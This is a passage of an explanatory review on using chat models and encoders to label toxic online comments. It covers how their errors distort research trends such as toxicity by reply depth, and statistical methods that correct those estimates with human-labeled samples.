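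They also report that the assistants' labels reduced false alarms, but misses rose from 12 to 39 and recall fell from 0.95 to 0.84. These figures don't support their claim that there was no notable loss of recall. A newspaper would probably welcome this trade-off if it wants to avoid deleting legitimate comments, but it might prefer the untuned model if it wants to catch nearly all abuse.

A model can learn a group's threshold for flagging comments in addition to its judgment. The activists flagged few harmless comments but missed many harmful ones, and the model fine-tuned on their labels did the same.

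The size of these effects is uncertain because the tuned models used a different prompt from the one that gave the untuned model its 0.79. According to the supplement by Umansky and colleagues, the untuned model scored only 0.54 with the tuned models' prompt, because it missed 144 of the 238 harmful comments. Tuning on any group's labels improved greatly on that score, so even the weaker labels had value as training data. The practical advice still holds, since a better prompt alone did more than tuning on most groups' labels.

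The counts for every tuned model add up to all 494 comments, so the test apparently included the comments used for training. With 250 training comments, that would be about half of the test. A model that memorized its training labels would be about as accurate on that half as the labels themselves, which would produce some of the reported link between label quality and accuracy. Testing only on the other 244 comments would show how much of the link remains.

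The Swiss and German results are compatible. In both studies, crowdworkers' labels were no better than a good chat model's, so a researcher gains little by buying thousands of crowdworkers' labels for training. A few hundred careful labels from trained people may still help. However, the Swiss study tuned a chat model while the German one trained encoders, and neither trained an encoder on research assistants' labels. GPT-5.2 is also much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so people may now need to be better than these research assistants to improve on its labels.

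### Keeping only the labels that people and the model share

A team with old human labels can combine them with a chat model's. The games company Ubisoft did this to extend ToxBuster, its chat filter, beyond English. In *Unified Game Moderation*, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) took 15 public datasets whose raters had used many definitions of toxicity and had GPT-4o-mini relabel each text under Ubisoft's categories. They kept only the texts that the model and the original raters agreed were toxic or agreed were harmless, then trained an encoder on them.

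GPT-4o-mini wasn't reliable enough to use alone. The researchers tested it on English game chat that three raters had labeled unanimously. Its F1 for the exact category was only 0.29 on the messages it called toxic, compared with 0.68 on the subset that the raters also called toxic. Some of that gain is automatic because the subset excludes every false alarm, but it also shows that false alarms were common.

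The filter discarded between 10% and 69% of each dataset and changed the base rates. In one German dataset, the share of toxic texts rose from 34% to 54%, which could teach an encoder to flag texts as toxic too often. When people checked the encoder on real game chat in French, German, Portuguese and Russian, its macro-F1 across the toxicity categories ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, compared with 0.45 on English chat from one of the games.

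The discarded texts are probably the most useful for learning where the boundary lies, because the raters and the model disagreed about them. Yang and colleagues planned to have moderators review them but hadn't yet done so. Reviewing them would be a good use of a small budget for human labels.

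## Can research findings rest on a chat model's labels?

Researchers usually use labels to study patterns across many comments, such as whether an argument becomes more toxic as it goes on or whether one news site's readers are ruder than another's. A chat model's labels can give the wrong answer to these questions even when they agree fairly well with human raters, because the result depends on which comments the model mislabels. Errors spread evenly over all comments make a real trend look weaker, while an error rate that changes with the variable under study can create a false trend or reverse a real one.

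Human labels for a random sample of comments can correct a finding based on a chat model's labels. On one large set of news comments, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out a false trend.

### How errors create a trend

Suppose a researcher measures how toxicity changes with reply depth, which is 0 for a comment that opens a thread, 1 for a reply to it, and so on. In an invented corpus, the share of toxic comments rises by one percentage point per level. An annotator finds 80% of toxic comments and flags 8% of harmless ones at every depth, so the share of comments it flags rises by 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 points per level. The measured trend has the right direction but is 28% too weak.

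Yue and Vance give an example in which the annotator's errors vary with comment depth. Each depth from 0 to 6 has the same number of comments, and 10% of them are toxic. The annotator again finds 80% of toxic comments, but the share of harmless comments it flags rises by one percentage point per depth, from 5% at depth 0 to 11% at depth 6.

| Reply depth | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flagged |
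|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

The flag rate rises by 0.9 points per level although toxicity doesn't change. The annotator would probably pass a routine check, because its kappa is 0.58, higher than a single rater's 0.43 on Civil Comments.

Yue and Vance's general formula separates the two effects. Let z be 1 for a comment that raters call toxic and 0 otherwise, and let y be the annotator's label. A linear trend is a weighted sum of labels, L(z) = Σ wᵢzᵢ. For reply depth x, the weight is

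wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

so comments deeper than average count positively and shallower ones negatively. If the annotator flags a share T of all toxic comments and a share F of all harmless ones, its trend differs from the raters' by

L(y) − L(z) = (T − F − 1) L(z) + Σ_harmless wᵢ(yᵢ − F) + Σ_toxic wᵢ(yᵢ − T)

The term with T − F − 1 is the shrinking caused by evenly spread errors. The sum over harmless comments is positive when false alarms are more common deep in threads, and the sum over toxic comments is positive when the annotator finds a larger share of the toxic comments there. As long as T is greater than F, only these two sums can create or reverse a trend. In the example, the whole 0.9 comes from the sum over harmless comments.

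### The false rise in news comments

Across 1.25 million news comments, toxicity falls by 0.12 points per level of depth according to the raters' labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to Claude Haiku 5.5's. That increase amounts to 4.7 points over five levels, in a corpus where only 7.6% of comments are toxic. According to Claude Sonnet 5.5's labels on a 5% sample, toxicity rises by 1.24 points per level.

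Haiku's trend differs from the raters', and 90% of this distortion comes from false alarms whose rate varies with reply depth. These false alarms occur mainly because Haiku tends to flag comments that contain "you". Second-person words appear in 23% of harmless opening comments and 61% of harmless comments six or more replies down. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" throughout the 5% sample, two-thirds of the distortion disappeared.

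There is little sign that the original raters missed toxicity in deep replies. Rated toxicity also fell slightly with depth when raters saw the comment being answered, and at every vote threshold from 30% to 80% on the 5% sample. However, among comments that raters called harmless, the share that at least one rater marked as an identity attack rose by 0.12 points per level, and the share that the site's moderators rejected rose by 0.25 points. Neither rise is more than a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false alarms.

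A typical study would be misled by Haiku's labels. Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and tested each for a significant rise or fall. Tests on Haiku's labels gave a different result from tests on the raters' labels in 70% to 100% of samples, depending on sample size, and the opposite result in up to 48%. Tests on a single rater's labels gave a different result in 15% to 37% of samples, but never the opposite one. Haiku's labels also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that the raters' labels clearly ranked by toxicity.

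### Prompts, error rates and agreement

None of the prompts Yue and Vance tried removed the distortion, and several made it worse. The table gives results from the 5% sample. The figures for the warning and the examples are calculated from published changes.

| Change to Haiku's prompt or settings | Distortion, points per level |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| Told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 1.50 |
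| Eight labeled examples | 1.53 |
| Extended thinking | 2.07 |

The eight examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with raters but increased the distortion. A researcher who chose the prompt with the highest kappa would therefore have gotten a more distorted trend. Showing Haiku the previous comment also increased the distortion among replies, from 1.29 to 1.59. Asking for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagging only as many comments as the raters did helped most. This reduced the distortion to 0.39, though the trend was still in the wrong direction.

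The textbook correction for average error rates backfires here. It divides the measured trend by T − F, which for Haiku is 0.65 − 0.188, or about 0.46, so the measured rise of 0.93 becomes 2.02. The division undoes the shrinking of the trend, but it also magnifies the part of the measured rise that comes from false alarms.

Even high agreement with the raters doesn't guarantee accurate findings. Yue and Vance prove that an annotator with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many comments as the raters do, could produce any depth trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level on this corpus. The extremes require every error to fall on the comments that move the trend most, which is unlikely in practice. Across the chat models and encoders they tested, higher kappa usually went with less distortion, and no annotator with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend's sign or produced a significant trend where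 the raters' labels had none. But no chat model reached a kappa above 0.33 on the news comments. When seven chat models flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed most with the raters but also distorted the depth trend most.

A more informative check is to measure the trend only among comments that raters call harmless, where any flag is a false alarm. On those comments, Haiku's flags rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single rater's rose by 0.01.

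### Do encoders distort findings too?

Encoders can also distort findings, though Detoxify didn't produce the false rise in toxicity with reply depth. The table compares three findings on the news comments: the change in toxicity per reply level, the change in toxicity each time an article's comment section doubles in size, and how many times as likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. "Matched" means the encoder flagged as many comments as the raters did.

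| Labels from | Per reply level | Per doubling of comment section | Toxic reply to a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | −0.12 | +0.32 | 2.39 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.93 | +1.43 | 1.80 times |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | −0.04 | +0.15 | 3.44 times |
| Detoxify, matched | +0.01 | +0.32 | 2.70 times |
| IMSYPP, usual setting | −0.81 | +1.58 | 1.72 times |
| IMSYPP, matched | −0.50 | +0.34 | 2.47 times |

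IMSYPP's false alarms are most common near the top of a thread, which makes the fall in abuse further down look steeper than it is. The estimated trend in the comment sections depends heavily on the threshold. The two encoders' estimates differ by a factor of ten at their usual thresholds, but both come close to the raters' figure once their flag rates match.

Avalle and colleagues found in 2024 that, on eight platforms, longer conversations are more toxic. They measured toxicity with Perspective and used Detoxify and IMSYPP as checks. On the news comments, both encoders get the direction of the comment-section trend right, but their estimate of its size depends on the threshold.

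Even an encoder that agrees closely with raters can get the size of a trend wrong. Attacks rise by 7.27 points per level within the Wikipedia conversations, and Detoxify understates that rise by 0.54 points, although its kappa with raters is 0.91.

### How often would a study reach the wrong conclusion?

The depth trend is one finding from one corpus. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem across social science. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of the choice of model or prompt.

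They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as those with and without a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

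| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 34% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. On the three tasks that concern hate speech, GPT-4o's risk was 26% for labeling explicit hate speech, 34% for sorting implicit hate speech into six types, and 39% for identifying the target from 26 options.

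The human labels count as showing an effect only if a p-value falls below 0.05, so a tiny change in the labels can turn a correct conclusion into a wrong one. In a robustness check, the human and model estimates differed by more than chance in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. Conclusions drawn from 1,000 hand-labeled texts alone still had about a 20% risk of being wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which raters disagreed, which probably made the labeling easier than in a real study.

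The usual signs of reliable labels did little to predict whether conclusions would be correct. Wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where people agreed closely, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct ones. Prompt length and the inclusion of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain.

A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. They note that trained classifiers carry the same risk of error but are harder to manipulate,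 since creating a new annotator by rewording a prompt takes little effort.

### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

The remedy is to measure the model's errors on a random sample and subtract their effect from the result. To estimate how common toxicity is, a researcher would:

1. Have the model label every comment.
2. Draw a random sample and have people label it.
3. Calculate the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample.
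4. Add that difference to the model's overall flag rate.

Haiku flags 22.3% of the news comments. In a typical random sample of 1,000 comments, it would flag about 223 and raters would call 76 toxic, a difference of 14.7 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from Haiku's rate gives a corrected estimate of 7.6%, which matches the raters' rate.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ:

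estimate = λ × (average model label, rest of corpus) + average of (human label − λ × model label), sample

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, no matter how biased the model is. With λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model, and with λ = 1 the formula is essentially the same as the four steps above.

The margin of error depends on λ. Based on Haiku's error rates, 1,000 human labels alone would give a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points. Setting λ to 1 would widen it to ±2.6, because Haiku's many false alarms add noise. The best λ is about 0.19, which gives a margin only slightly narrower than using the human labels alone.

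*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. For Haiku on the news comments, R² is about 0.09, so a researcher would need only about 9% fewer human labels. For GPT-5.4-mini on Reddit posts about AI, where its kappa was 0.72, R² is about 0.5, so a researcher would need about half as many. Using the model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can help further, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found for regressions.

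### Correcting a regression

A trend needs a label for every comment in the regression. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, provides one by giving each comment a pseudo-label:

pseudo-label = g + (R/π)(human label − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other facts about the comment. R is 1 if a person labeled the comment and 0 if not, and π is the comment's chance of entering the sample.

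Suppose g is 0.3 and people label a random 10% of comments. A comment outside the sample keeps the value 0.3. A toxic comment in the sample gets 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3, and a harmless one gets 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7. These values make no sense as labels for single comments, but their averages are correct. A toxic comment has a 90% chance of getting 0.3 and a 10% chance of getting 7.3, which averages 1, and a harmless comment averages 0. When the researcher runs the regression on these pseudo-labels, the model's errors no longer bias the trend, even if they correlate with depth.

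The method depends on knowing π. If someone hand-picks the comments that look doubtful and keeps no record of how, the correction isn't valid.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on 18 tasks and found little bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) summarizes a test with only 25 human labels, in which the intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task, so with so few labels the rate can fall well short of the intended 95%.

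### How many human labels are enough?

A simple random sample wastes labels on comments that hardly affect the trend. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, starts with a small pilot sample and fits a classifier that predicts the human labels from the chat model's scores, encoders' scores and each comment's place in the conversation. It then selects more comments in four rounds, giving a higher chance of selection to those that weigh heavily in the trend or whose labels are hard to predict. Threadsafe records these chances, so it can correct for the differences between them in the same way as above.

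For the depth trend on the news comments, Threadsafe's typical 95% margins were:

| Human-labeled comments | Margin, points per level |
|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

The trend is −0.12 in the raters' labels and 0.93 in Haiku's. A sample of 1,000 human labels is enough to rule out Haiku's rise, but 250 is too few. Even 8,000 can't distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend. At the prices in the TikTok study, having four crowdworkers label each of 1,000 comments would cost roughly $200 to $330. Questions about pairs of comments cost more because they need more labels. Detecting the size of the error in a model-based estimate of the link between toxic comments and toxic replies usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and sometimes more.

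In simulated studies with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning and half as wide as those from randomly chosen human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections: design-based supervised learning and the method of *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), which uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people label. Both reduced false differences but missed many more real ones than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that included a model's labels.

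The two results conflict less than they appear to. A correction can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed only if the model predicts those labels well, and many of the models Baumann and colleagues tested did not. Threadsafe also gains a lot from choosing comments that matter for the trend, whichever model it uses. In both studies, uncorrected labels were the least reliable way to avoid false findings.

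An ordinary confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the sample size in advance, so they shouldn't report one if they kept collecting labels until the result looked clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals for averages, such as the share of toxic comments, that remain valid when researchers stop collecting labels early.

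### When the human labels are noisy

A correction can only make the result match the human labels in the sample, so if those labels are poor, the result will be too. Chew and Williams (2026) demonstrated this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, using about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. They asked how much less likely logged-in editors are to write personal attacks than editors who aren't logged in. Their reference answer, based on statistically cleaned labels from a separate panel of crowdworkers, was that the odds of a comment being an attack are 0.24 times as high for logged-in editors as for the others.

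A simple word-based classifier underestimated the difference, giving 0.36. Correcting the classifier with ordinary crowdworkers' labels for 10% of the comments barely helped, giving 0.34. In 200 repetitions, the confidence interval never contained the reference answer.

Chew and Williams then simulated an expert review of about a quarter of the sampled comments, using the reference labels as the expert's decisions. Their method uses the reviewed comments to correct the crowdworkers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. The bias almost disappeared, and the intervals contained the reference answer in 97.5% of repetitions. Using only the reviewed comments also removed the bias, but the typical error was 18% larger.

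They suggest having people label 10% to 20% of the corpus and having an expert review 10% to 25% of that sample. The expert should review more of the comments that the raters disagree on, but also some that they agree on, since raters can make the same mistake.

The number of raters per comment can also change a finding. In the news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was measured as 2.39 times as likely to be toxic when all of a comment's raters voted on its label, but only 1.63 times as likely when the label came from one rater. A researcher who corrects a model's labels with one rater's vote per comment will get a result close to the lower figure.
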